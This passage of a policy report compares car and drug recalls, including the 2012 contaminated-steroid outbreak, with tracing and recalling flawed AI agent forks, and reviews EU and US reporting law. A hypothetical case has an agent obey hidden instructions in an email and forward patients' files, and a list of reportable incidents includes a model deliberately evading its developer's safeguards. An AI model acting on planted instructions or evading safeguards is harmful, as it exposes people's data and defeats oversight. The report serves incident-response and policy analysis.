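| Proof of repair | Dealer's record for that VIN | Tests and records from the running agent |

Like a child seat, and unlike a car, an agent has no number plate or entry in a state register. NHTSA notes that owners of recalled child seats, tyres and equipment are hard to reach, and that completion rates for these products have traditionally been lower than for vehicles. The 65.8% average for vehicles is therefore probably an optimistic forecast for agents.

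A software update can reach every connected deployment that accepts updates from the original project within hours, while reaching 82% of the Ford Rangers took ten months of intensive effort. A fork's maintainers have to adapt the fix first, and an operator with local edits may have switched off automatic updates to protect them.

Voluntary registration would be the simplest way to reach operators. During installation, Marlpit could ask for an email address and promise to use it only for safety notices. The agency could give a shared address, such as one for its IT support, so that notices would still arrive after an employee left. Many people would decline, and some addresses would go out of date, as car owners' addresses do. The list would also be valuable to attackers if it showed who was running which version.

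Registration could work without recording the operator's identity. The installer could create a random number for each deployment and report it with the framework version and model. This would let the maintainers count the known deployments that had installed a fix. But the numbers would be less reliable than VINs, because copying a virtual machine would also copy its number, and reinstalling the software would create a new one.

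An *update check*, in which the agent regularly asks a server whether its version has a known problem, could reach people who never register. There are two main ways to build one:

- The agent sends its version and model to the server, which replies with any relevant warnings. The maintainers can see how many old copies remain, but they also learn which version is running at each network address.
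- The agent downloads the complete list of warnings and looks for its own version locally. The server still receives the agent's network address and the time of the request, but not its version or model, so the maintainers cannot tell whether anyone has installed the fix.

The second design seems the better default for warnings, since it does not reveal which addresses have a vulnerable version. Operators willing to help measure completion could send a short confirmation after they update. The count would be incomplete, but the maintainers could report it as a minimum.

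Forks complicate both designs. If the consultant copied Marlpit's update check without changing it, Dunnock 1.0.0 might request warnings for "version 1.0.0" and receive those meant for a much older version of Marlpit. A list that used commit identifiers and recorded ancestry would avoid this mistake. The list's address also has to keep working after a rename. For example, an agent that checked one of OpenClaw's old domains for warnings would have found nothing.

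Model providers could help as Virginia's toll service did. They already have their customers' billing addresses, and if a framework's requests include its name, they can see which accounts use it. Hazel 1's developer could email every account that sends requests from Dunnock without giving the consultant any names. NHTSA's toll and insurance partners had similar contact details, but many insurers were reluctant to take part because of legal risks and concern for their brands. Providers may have the same worries, and customers may object to having their traffic used this way. The method also would not reach the clinic in Ghent if the clinic runs Larch 4 on its own computer, because no provider would have an account for it.

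## Medicine recalls: contaminated steroid lots and biosimilar names

No register links a vial of medicine to the patient who receives it, the way state registers link cars to their owners. Manufacturers sell to wholesalers, pharmacies and clinics, and usually only the last business to handle a vial knows the patient's name. Medicine recalls rely on the *lot number*, which the manufacturer puts on every container from one production run. In 2012, US health officials used three lot numbers to find more than 13,000 people who might have received contaminated injections, although many clinics had not recorded which patients received which lot.

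### From one patient to three lots

On 18 September 2012 the Tennessee Department of Health received a report of a patient with fungal meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord that is extremely rare in people with healthy immune systems. The patient had received a steroid injection for back pain 46 days earlier, according to *Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone Injections* (Smith, Schaefer and colleagues, 2013). Within a week the department knew of eight possible cases, all from one clinic.

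*Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone in Tennessee*, by Kainer, Reagan and colleagues, reports that investigators considered the clinic as a possible source but found no recent construction, water damage or relevant lapses in sterile technique there. The clinic had used several of the same products on all eight patients, including an antiseptic, a local anaesthetic and the steroid methylprednisolone acetate. The steroid came from the New England Compounding Center (NECC), a compounding pharmacy in Massachusetts. Compounding pharmacies mix medicines themselves, in principle to suit an individual patient's prescription.

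Officials contacted NECC on 25 September, and the company said it had received no reports of harm from these lots. The next day it recalled three lots and gave officials an invoice list of the 76 facilities that had received them. On 27 September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of a similar patient in North Carolina, which suggested a problem with a product rather than with one clinic. The steroid was still only the most likely cause, because the North Carolina clinic had also used the same brands of anaesthetic and antiseptic. On 4 October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had found fungus in unopened vials.

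The recall therefore came eight days before the laboratory evidence. Data from the first clinic later supported the decision. Of the 656 people who had received the steroid there, 58 developed infections, but none of the 124 who had procedures without the steroid were infected. At the steroid group's rate, about 11 of those 124 would have been infected.

### From the lots to other patients

The numbers of the three lots begin with dates in May, June and August 2012. Together they contained 17,675 vials, which NECC had sent to 23 states. From 28 September, health departments worked with the facilities to list everyone who might have received an injection from them. The tracing used different records at each step:

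| Question | Where investigators found the answer |
|---|---|
| Which products did the first patients have in common? | Clinic records |
| Which lots had the clinic used? | Invoices and leftover vials |
| Which other facilities had received those lots? | NECC's invoices |
| Who had steroid injections there, and when? | Clinic records |
| Which lot did each patient receive? | Often no record, so they estimated it from dates and stock |

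NECC's invoices narrowed a national search to 76 addresses but didn't name patients. Clinic records supplied the names but often omitted the lot numbers. In those cases, according to Smith and colleagues, the facility estimated when it had used the three lots and included everyone who received the steroid during that period. The Tennessee clinics had recorded no lot numbers for patients, so Kainer and colleagues estimated them by counting back from the remaining vials, using the volume each procedure needed.

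This produced a list of 13,534 people, and by 19 October health departments had contacted about 99% of them at least once. The list probably included some people who had received a safe lot, but that error is acceptable in a warning because missing somebody who needed treatment would have been far worse.

The missing lot numbers caused more problems in the later analysis. The lot was known for only 536 of the 728 patients with detailed case forms. Using those cases, Smith and colleagues estimated 6 infections per 1,000 millilitres used from the May lot, 40 from the June lot and 22 from the August lot. But if all the cases with an unknown lot had come from the August lot, its rate would have been 71, the highest of the three.

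Finding patients also took repeated calls and visits, not just a list. *North Carolina's Final Report on the Multi-state Outbreak of Fungal Infections* (Griese and Moore, 2013) reports that three facilities in the state identified 313 exposed people. Staff telephoned each person at least three times, and nurses then visited those who hadn't answered. As a last resort, officials asked a patient's doctor for an emergency contact, or asked neighbours whether the patient was away. They reached everyone by 11 October.

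Some people received the steroid from one organisation while another held their medical records. No US military facility had bought the recalled lots, but service members could have received injections at civilian clinics. *Department of Defense Response to a Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis* (Peterson, Clark and colleagues, 2013) reports that data on such outside care typically took four to six months to reach the military, compared with seven to ten days for most outpatient data from its own facilities. A company that buys an agent as a service could face a similar delay if only its supplier knows which framework the agent uses.

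CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections* (2015) gives a final count of 753 cases and 64 deaths. One of the last two cases appeared 26 months after the injection, and McCotter, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the steroid had caused it (*Update on Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone Injections*). The Department of Justice, citing court documents, reports more than 100 deaths. CDC stopped updating its count in October 2015, which may explain part of the difference.

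### How much of the steroid the recall caught

Most of the contaminated steroid had already been given to patients when NECC recalled it. In *Estimated Deaths and Illnesses Averted During Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*, Smith, Derado and colleagues (2015) used shipping dates and reorders to estimate how quickly each facility used its stock. The shipping records they used listed 75 facilities instead of 76.

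| Lot | Shipped | Estimated amount recalled before use |
|---|---|---|
| May | 11,773 mL | None |
| June | 10,847 mL | 132 mL (1%) |
| August | 7,021 mL | 3,018 mL (43%) |

The recall stopped about a tenth of the steroid, but it probably prevented about 153 cases of meningitis or stroke by mid-October (95% confidence interval 61 to 467). The older vials were becoming more dangerous, so the doses the recall stopped would have been among the most harmful.

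Reaching people who had already received the injection probably saved more lives. Of patients diagnosed by 4 October, 28% died within 60 days, compared with 6% of those diagnosed later. Smith and colleagues estimate that the recall, the warnings and earlier treatment together prevented 124 deaths. They attribute about 81 of these to better survival among people who fell ill, and about 43 to preventing illness.

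The figure of 81 is right only if the later patients would otherwise have died at the earlier rate. Some had milder illness and might have recovered without the warnings. But the death rate also fell from 39% to 8% among patients with laboratory-confirmed infections, so milder cases without a fungal infection can't explain the whole improvement.

The tenants in Leeds whose bank details have leaked are in the position of the injected patients, and they too need a warning.

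### Serial numbers on medicine packages

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act became law in November 2013. It is aimed mainly at counterfeit, stolen and otherwise dangerous medicines, but officials can also use its records in recalls. Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code, a package's product identifier must include four pieces of information in a form that both people and machines can read. The table shows them for an invented box of tablets.

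| Part | Example | What it identifies | Nearest equivalent in Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product code | 12345-678-90 | The medicine and type of package | The package name, marlpit |
| Serial number | K7Q2M9 | This particular box | None |
| Lot number | B1142 | The production run | The hash of release 2.3.1 |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2028 | When the medicine becomes too old to use | The end of support for release 2.3.1 |

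Companies must pass on *transaction information* when they sell the medicine. This includes the product code, lot number, number of containers, date, and the names and addresses of the buyer and seller. Since November 2023, the law has required companies to exchange this information electronically and to identify each package. A separate section of the U.S. Code requires systems that can quickly gather these records, going back to the manufacturer, when officials request them for a recall.

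The law also covers repackaged medicines, which are something like forks. A company that repackages a medicine puts its own identifier on the new package. For at least six years, it must keep records linking that identifier to the original manufacturer's. If software companies had the same duty, the makers of Rookery Office would have to record which copy of Marlpit was in each version of their suite, even though customers saw only the name Rookery.

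FDA has phased in enforcement because many companies had trouble connecting their systems. According to RXinsider's *What's The BUZZ?*, exemptions ran until 27 May 2025 for eligible manufacturers and repackagers, 27 August for wholesalers and 27 November for larger pharmacies. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives small dispensers, including small pharmacies, until 27 November 2027. They qualify if the company that owns them has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians on 27 November 2026.

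ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains that the exemption is automatic but covers only some of the newer requirements. Small pharmacies still have to buy from authorised suppliers, investigate suspicious products and keep access to transaction data. NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) reports that more than 500 small pharmacies and other small dispensers answered an FDA survey on whether they could trace individual packages. FDA will use the survey to assess what small dispensers can manage.

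Even with full enforcement, the tracing required by the law stops before the patient. Dispensing a medicine on a prescription does not count as a transaction, so the pharmacy passes on no transaction information. The tracing duties for pharmacies also exempt licensed practitioners who administer medicines in their normal practice, such as a doctor giving injections at a pain clinic. Officials could trace a box to the clinic, which is about as far as they could trace one using NECC's invoices in 2012.

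The law might not have covered NECC's vials either, because it excludes medicines that a pharmacy compounds in compliance with other sections of the code. NECC's compliance was doubtful, but a pharmacy that believed it qualified for the exclusion would have had no reason to put serial numbers on its vials.

### Similar medicines with one name

*Biological medicines* are usually made in or from living cells, and small changes in production can alter them. A *biosimilar* is another company's close copy of an existing biological medicine. *Recommendations on how to ensure the safety and effectiveness of biosimilars* explains that biosimilars, unlike ordinary generics, may differ subtly from the original and from each other. A report of harm must therefore identify the specific product.

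The name of the active substance often can't identify which manufacturer's version a patient took. Every medicine has an international nonproprietary name, and after a patent expires all manufacturers may use it, as *EU pharmacovigilance regulatory requirements of anticancer biosimilar monoclonal antibodies* notes. Suppose three companies each supply 100,000 patients with a medicine under the same name. Two versions cause a blood disorder in 2 patients each, and the third causes it in 20. If reports give only the shared name, regulators see 24 cases among 300,000 patients, or 8 per 100,000. That is four times the true rate for the safer versions and less than half the rate for the dangerous one.

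Between 1998 and 2004, more patients in Europe developed a condition in which antibodies stop the body from making red blood cells. *Biosimilars 101* reports that investigators eventually linked the increase to a manufacturing change in Eprex, a medicine for anaemia. Even though only three medicines of its type were on the market, finding the responsible one was slow and difficult. Europe now has many more of these medicines, including one biosimilar that companies sell under three brand names.

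Recording only "OpenClaw" in incident reports could hide a dangerous derivative in the same way. If QClaw had a high rate of leaks and the other derivatives did not, a pooled count would make all of them look moderately risky.

### Suffixes, brand names and batch numbers

FDA tried to solve the problem with its 2017 guidance, which gave newly licensed biological medicines a suffix of four meaningless lower-case letters after the shared name. For example, the infliximab biosimilar Inflectra is infliximab-dyyb. The original medicine, Remicade, is plain infliximab, and in 2019 FDA proposed leaving older products without suffixes. A report that lists only "infliximab" could therefore refer to Remicade or to a biosimilar whose suffix the reporter forgot.

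Critics also feared that suffixes would make biosimilars look inferior. In 2015 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that doctors might wrongly infer meaningful clinical differences from the suffixes, which could reduce competition. Random letters are also hard to remember. A suffix distinguishes one company's product from another's but does not distinguish production runs, so it could not have separated Eprex made before the manufacturing change from Eprex made afterwards.

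European rules require reports of suspected side effects from biological medicines to give the brand name and batch number (another term for lot number), according to *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product*. The batch number could reveal a change like the one in Eprex, if the report includes it.

Synthetic copies of some biological medicines fall outside these rules because they aren't biological products. Companies can sell some of them under the generic name alone, so reports may not identify the manufacturer. But one company's synthetic teriparatide, a bone medicine, has 11 brand names in different European countries. Someone looking for a pattern of harm would need to know that all 11 are the same product, much as someone searching for OpenClaw's flaws needs to know its former names.

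Specialists at a 2021 World Health Organization meeting agreed that reports should give the nonproprietary name, brand name, manufacturer, lot number and country of origin, according to *WHO informal consultation on revision of guidelines*. The draft guidelines had dropped the country of origin, but the participants decided that it was useful.

### How often reporters leave out the batch number

Reporters may not supply more identifiers just because they are asked to. Klein and colleagues studied how Dutch hospitals and side-effect reports identify biological medicines. *Biosimilars in Oncology* cites their finding that 76% of the reports had a traceable brand name but only 5% had a batch number.

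A doctor or patient may remember a brand name months later, but hardly anyone remembers a batch number such as 06292012@26. Recording the number at the time also takes effort. The barcodes on some biological medicines don't include it, so a nurse who scans the package may still have to type it by hand.

Records made during treatment also limit what a reporter can find afterwards, and recovering a lot number that nobody saved can take a lot of work. In the NECC outbreak, teams of investigators used invoices and leftover vials to identify the lot for 74% of patients with detailed forms. That figure isn't comparable with the Dutch 5%, because the investigators were looking for three known lots, while the Dutch reports came from people who may not have known that the lot number mattered.

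Incident forms for AI agents include fields for version and model even less consistently, and the people filling them in are no more likely to know a commit identifier. A required field might help somewhat, but it could also lead people to type "latest", which would no longer identify the version after the next release.

### Where a software build differs from a lot

The closest equivalent to a drug lot is one build of a framework running with one model version. Everyone who runs Marlpit 2.3.1 with the same version of Larch 4 has the same code and weights, just as everyone injected from the June lot received steroid from the same production run. If one deployment proves dangerous, the others should be checked too.

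A drug lot has a known size, however. NECC knew how many vials it had shipped, so officials could compare the number they found with that total. Marlpit's maintainers have only a download count, so they couldn't calculate how many copies remained.

A clinic also doesn't normally alter the contents of a vial and pass it on under another label. The Leeds agency edited Marlpit's code, and the clinic in Ghent replaced Dunnock's model. After such changes, the build number no longer matches the software the operator runs.

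Vials from the same lot can differ in risk, though. At one clinic, Kainer and colleagues found infections in 3% of patients who had received only newer vials from the June lot, but in 19% of those who had received only vials more than 50 days old. The fungus had probably multiplied in storage. An agent can also become more dangerous without changing, for example when attackers learn about a flaw in it. The date of an incident therefore matters even if the version is known.

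A late fix can do more good for software than for medicine. A patient uses a dose once, and the recall came too late for the entire May lot. An agent from May may still be running in September, and repairing it then can still prevent most of the harm it would have done.

The outbreak also shows that a recall should extend beyond a single lot when the production process itself is in doubt. As FDA lost confidence in NECC's production, the recall grew from three lots to all the company's spinal injections and then to everything it made. In North Carolina, this raised the number of facilities to contact from 3 to 22 and then to 84. If somebody had tampered with the system that builds Marlpit's releases, recalling only release 2.3.1 would be too narrow for the same reason.

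A suffix is a useful model for naming forks because it keeps the family name. If Dunnock were called "marlpit-dunnock", a search for Marlpit would find it, and readers could still tell the two apart. But the FDA can assign suffixes because it licenses each medicine, and no equivalent body licenses forks. Marlpit's maintainers might object on trademark grounds, and the consultant in Porto might not want to advertise a competitor. A fixed name also can't reflect later changes in a product's ancestry, which seem to have occurred with Kilo Code, whereas an SBOM's ancestry entry can be updated.

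### Identifiers the software should record itself

People are reasonably good at reporting a product's name and what happened to them. The Dutch figures suggest that they shouldn't have to supply long version numbers. An agent framework could save these automatically and attach them when somebody files a report:

| Identifier | When the software should save it |
|---|---|
| Framework name, commit and upstream | At startup |
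| Hash of the installed code, including local edits | At startup and after every change |
| Model producer and exact version | With every reply from the model |
| Hash of the instructions and settings | At startup and after every change |
| Available tools and their versions | At startup and after every change |
| Random deployment number | At installation |
| Date and time | With every action |

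The most important entries are the commit, the code hash and the exact model version, because an operator is unlikely to know them and may be unable to recover them after an update. The hash of the instructions is the next most important, because it can show that two deployments used the same template.

Unlike complete logs, these entries do not need to contain personal data. For a hosted model, the provider would have to include the model's exact version in each reply, because otherwise the framework could save only the name it requested.

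Some records will still be missing. Investigators can then use the clinics' method of working out when the faulty version was probably in use and warning everyone who ran the agent during that period. The bakery in Braga might get an unnecessary warning, but it could check its deployment faster than a nurse can find a patient who has moved.

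## Who must report and recall modified software under current law

US carmakers must by law report safety defects and repair the cars. Nobody has a similar general duty for AI agents, but four recent laws impose some similar requirements. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security rules for software and connected hardware on the EU market. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents.

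Most of the duties that matter for recalls have not started yet:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| CRA reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| RAISE Act incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Manufacturers' other CRA duties, including SBOMs and recalls | 11 December 2027 |
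| AI Act duties for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates. Other changes apply from 2 December 2026, but those that the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists for that date concern prohibited practices and AI-generated content, not recalls.

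### Volunteers who give the software away

Suppose Marlpit's maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and the consultant in Porto has set up a company that sells Dunnock, its fork of Marlpit. The dental clinic in Ghent bought Dunnock and switched the agent's model from Hazel 1 to Larch 4. An attacker then sends the clinic an email with hidden instructions, and the agent forwards patients' files to a stranger. The table shows what each party would have to do under the CRA once it fully applies.

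| Duty | Marlpit's volunteers | Company in Porto | Clinic in Ghent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw up an SBOM | No | Yes | No |
| Report an exploited flaw to the authorities | No | Yes | No |
| Warn users | No | Yes, its own | No |
| Tell Marlpit's maintainers about the flaw | Not applicable | Probably | No |
| Tell the makers of other forks | No | No | No |
| Repair, withdraw or recall the product | No | Yes | No |

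The volunteers have no duties under the CRA because it covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Giving away open-source software without making money from it doesn't count as commercial, however many people use it. GitHub and npm have no duties either, because hosting a package does not by itself count as supplying it. So the CRA doesn't require anyone to warn people who installed Marlpit directly, as the letting agency in Leeds did. The same would be true if the agency were in Dublin, inside the EU.

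The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance on such questions in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a donation link doesn't make a project commercial, even if donations exceed the project's costs, though it may if a donation is in effect the price of access. Selling consultancy or technical support separately doesn't make the software commercial either.

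Requiring users' personal data can make a free project commercial, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. This affects registration, one of the ways Marlpit's volunteers could learn who runs the software. Letting users leave an email address for safety notices should not make the project commercial, because registration isn't a condition of use. If the volunteers made registration compulsory and also used the addresses for marketing, they could become a manufacturer with all the duties in the middle column.

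A foundation that supports Marlpit could be an *open-source software steward*. A steward is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. An individual volunteer can't be one. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It faces no fines for failing to do so. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists stewards among those who report under the rules that began in September.

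A steward's duty to inform users applies only when a severe incident affects the systems the steward provides for development, such as a server that builds releases. If attackers exploit an ordinary coding flaw in Marlpit, the foundation must tell the authorities, but this article doesn't require it to tell users.

### The company that sells a fork

The company in Porto is a manufacturer because it develops Dunnock and markets it under its own name, even though volunteers wrote most of the code. It is responsible for the whole product, including the email reader it inherited.

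Its reporting duties have already begun. They also cover products on the market before December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026). After the company learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in Dunnock, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to ENISA and a national *CSIRT* (computer security incident response team), which passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

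A flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger this duty. None of OpenClaw's recorded flaws was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June, so even a company selling OpenClaw might have had few to report. The duty to report severe incidents is broader in one respect, because it depends on the incident's effect rather than on a known flaw. An incident is severe if it can harm the product's ability to protect sensitive data. The company would therefore probably have to report the leak in Ghent before anyone knew whether Dunnock's code or Larch 4 had caused it.

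But the company in Porto would first have to learn of the leak, and the CRA doesn't require the clinic to tell its supplier. EU data protection law does require the clinic to report the loss of patients' data to a data protection authority, and to warn the patients if the risk to them is high, but it doesn't require the clinic to notify the company. The clinic could also send a voluntary report to a CSIRT, which would have to inform the company if the report concerned an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident.

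Once the company knows, it must inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it is too slow, a CSIRT may inform them. The 72-hour notification must include "general information" about the product, but the law does not mention commits, ancestors or models. The Commission may specify the format of these notifications in more detail, so it could add fields for commits, ancestors and models without a new law.

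From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. Until then, the company in Porto has to tell the authorities about an exploited flaw in Marlpit's code but has no such duty to tell Marlpit. The 2027 rule clearly covers a product like Rookery Office, which bundles Marlpit as a component. It covers a fork less clearly, because the CRA defines a component as something "intended for integration" into a system and doesn't mention the software a product was forked from. A regulator could reasonably treat the inherited code as a component, but a company could argue that Dunnock is a separate product.

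Even on the broader reading, the warning goes only upstream. Marlpit's volunteers don't have to answer it, publish an advisory or contact other forks. Makers who sell those forks must exercise due diligence over the components they use. The CRA suggests checking public vulnerability databases, but as with PANDA and QEMU, a database may list the flaw only under the original project.

The SBOM could close part of this gap. It must cover at least the components the product uses directly (its top-level dependencies). It is again unclear whether these include a fork's ancestor, and the voluntary guidance from the G7 and CISA differs on this. The manufacturer must give the SBOM to the authorities on request but does not have to publish it, so the clinic might never see it.

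The company must also put an identifying number or other element on its product and give users a contact point. These rules resemble those for cars and medicines but don't create an owners' register. Businesses must be able to identify the *economic operators* (those with duties under the CRA, such as manufacturers, importers and distributors) that supplied them and, where they have the information, those they supplied. Neither Marlpit's volunteers nor the clinic is such a supplier or customer, so the company could comply without recording them.

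The company could also avoid most of these duties by changing its business. If customers used Dunnock through a website instead of installing it, the CRA would normally not apply, because the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that it excludes software users only access remotely. A different EU directive covers cloud services, but generally only those from medium-sized or larger companies. The consultant could instead close the company, give Dunnock away as an individual and charge separately for advice. According to Orrick's account of the guidance, the CRA would then not apply to the consultant at all.

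### When a modification creates a new manufacturer

A *substantial modification* is a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Anyone who makes such a change and then supplies the product commercially becomes a manufacturer.

A repair that only reduces risk is normally not a substantial modification. A new feature can be, such as the CRA's example of a new input element that needs its own checks. Dunnock's invoice reader is much like that example. But Marlpit was never on the market in the legal sense, so there was no product to modify. The company in Porto is a manufacturer because it sells Dunnock under its own name.

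The distinction affects who is responsible for the original code. If the Porto company had modified a commercial agent and passed it on under the original name, the company would be responsible only for the part its change affected, unless the change affected the security of the whole product. The original manufacturer would remain responsible for the rest and might not know that the modified version existed.

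A minor update also keeps the date on which the version it replaces legally entered the market. The draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases version 1.0.0 on 1 January 2028 and a small update, 1.0.1, two weeks later. Both versions count as having been on the market since 1 January. An investigator who has only that date can't tell which version a customer received.

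The clinic does not become a manufacturer by changing the model, however dangerous the change is, because it doesn't supply the modified software to anyone. It could become one if it installed the altered Dunnock for a hundred other dentists for a fee, depending partly on what the company in Porto had foreseen. A manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable use, and a model swap is easy to foresee when the software has a setting for choosing the model. The company should therefore have considered the risk of weaker models, even though it can't test every model a customer might choose.

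The CRA may not cover the model. It covers remote data processing only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. Hazel 1 is another company's hosted service, so it is probably not part of Dunnock. A company that sells an agent with its own hosted model, as Cursor did with Composer, would have a harder time excluding the model. The CRA also defines software as computer code, which may not include Larch 4's downloadable weights, because they are a file of learned numbers.

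### Recall, withdrawal and repair

The CRA takes its definitions of "recall" and "withdrawal" from an older EU regulation on product checks. A recall is a measure to get back a product that has already reached the end user, and a withdrawal is a measure to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. This definition of recall fits physical goods better than software, because sending a copy of Dunnock back to Porto would achieve nothing unless the clinic also deleted its own.

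The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a definition of recall that suits software better, covering measures to return an AI system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal again means stopping further supply. Both laws treat repair as a separate corrective measure, so a mandatory update to Dunnock would not be a recall in the EU. In the US, by contrast, Tesla's Autopilot update was part of a recall.

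From December 2027, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not meet the CRA's security requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. National *market surveillance authorities*, which check products on sale, can order a business to remove a serious risk or to withdraw or recall the product, even if the product complies with the CRA.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can order an EU-wide withdrawal or recall if national authorities haven't dealt with the problem, but it must first ask ENISA for an evaluation. The CRA's example is a widely available product with known vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and the manufacturer has not patched. A popular commercial derivative of OpenClaw could fit that description. But a volunteer project has no manufacturer to receive such an order. The authorities could order companies to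 stop selling Dunnock while the original Marlpit remained available on npm with the same flaw.

### The AI Act and high-risk systems

The AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for correcting, withdrawing, disabling or recalling them. A *provider* is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system and supplies or uses it under their own name. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the businesses using the system. An agent that books repairs or sorts invoices is not high-risk, so these duties would not cover the Leeds or Ghent deployments as described. The Act also mostly exempts systems under open-source licences, unless somebody supplies them for a high-risk or prohibited use or certain transparency rules apply.

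The clinic's position would change if it used Dunnock to rank job applicants, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. Anyone who changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk becomes its provider. Unlike under the CRA, the clinic could become a provider without selling the system to anyone. If it bought a recruitment agent and replaced the model in a way the original assessment had not foreseen, it could take over the provider's duties for its own copy.

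The original provider then stops being the provider of that copy but must give the new provider the information it needs. The original provider can avoid having to supply this information by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A small clinic could therefore have a duty to correct software it cannot repair.

Providers of high-risk systems must report *serious incidents* to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A business that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident. The CRA requires no such notice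 between Ghent and Porto. The reporting article is in a separate chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably won't apply in practice until the same dates.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whatever the model's use, and the Commission can require them to withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that further trains another developer's model as a provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor would have passed that threshold with Composer 2, since about three-quarters of the total computing power was used after the Kimi base model was trained. Whether Cursor had to report serious incidents would depend on how capable the resulting model was. A clinic that only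 selects a model doesn't take on these duties, because it does no training.

### Incident reports in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to *frontier developers*, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York adopted California's definition of the models covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers with high revenue have further duties, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and the law firm Davis Polk say that all frontier developers must report incidents.

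| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Required content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items |
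| Duty on a fork's maker or a deployer | None, unless also a frontier developer | None, unless also a frontier developer |
| Can the public report? | Yes | Yes |

The required items in a report, which CounselStack lists for California and IRMI for New York, don't separately include the model's version, the agent framework or the affected customers. A developer could write "an agent using one of our models" in the description and still supply all four items. Reporting is also required only for serious incidents. In California these include a catastrophe, serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The leak in Ghent would probably not have to be reported.

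A memo from New York's governor, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. That is fair to the developer, but the third party, who probably knows most about the modification, has no duty to add anything to the report.

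California requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model, according to Brookings. According to the bill's summary, which Sidley reproduces, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The company in Porto therefore could not count on reading a report about a model it uses. Sending a report does not by itself oblige the developer to warn customers or stop offering the model.

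### The original developer or the seller

The first argument for putting duties on the original developer is that it knows the code. Marlpit's volunteers wrote the email reader, so they can probably repair it faster than the consultant in Porto, and one good fix can work for every fork. If each seller is responsible for its own copy, dozens of small companies may have to solve the same problem separately, and some will lack the people to do it.

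But the volunteers don't know who sells forks of Marlpit, what those companies have changed or who their customers are, so they could not recall Dunnock even if the law required it. The CRA generally requires manufacturers to support their software for at least five years. Imposing that duty on unpaid maintainers like them would give them a strong reason to stop publishing. Existing copies would stay in use, with nobody upstream to repair them.

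Open-source developers raised this concern soon after the Commission proposed the CRA in 2022. Fermigier (2026) writes in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the final law and guidance spare individual contributors and projects that make no money. He adds that by mid-September the EU had no security attestation scheme for open-source software. The CRA allows for such a scheme, in which companies that use a component could pay for its assessment. This would be a good way to bring money to volunteers without giving them a manufacturer's duties.

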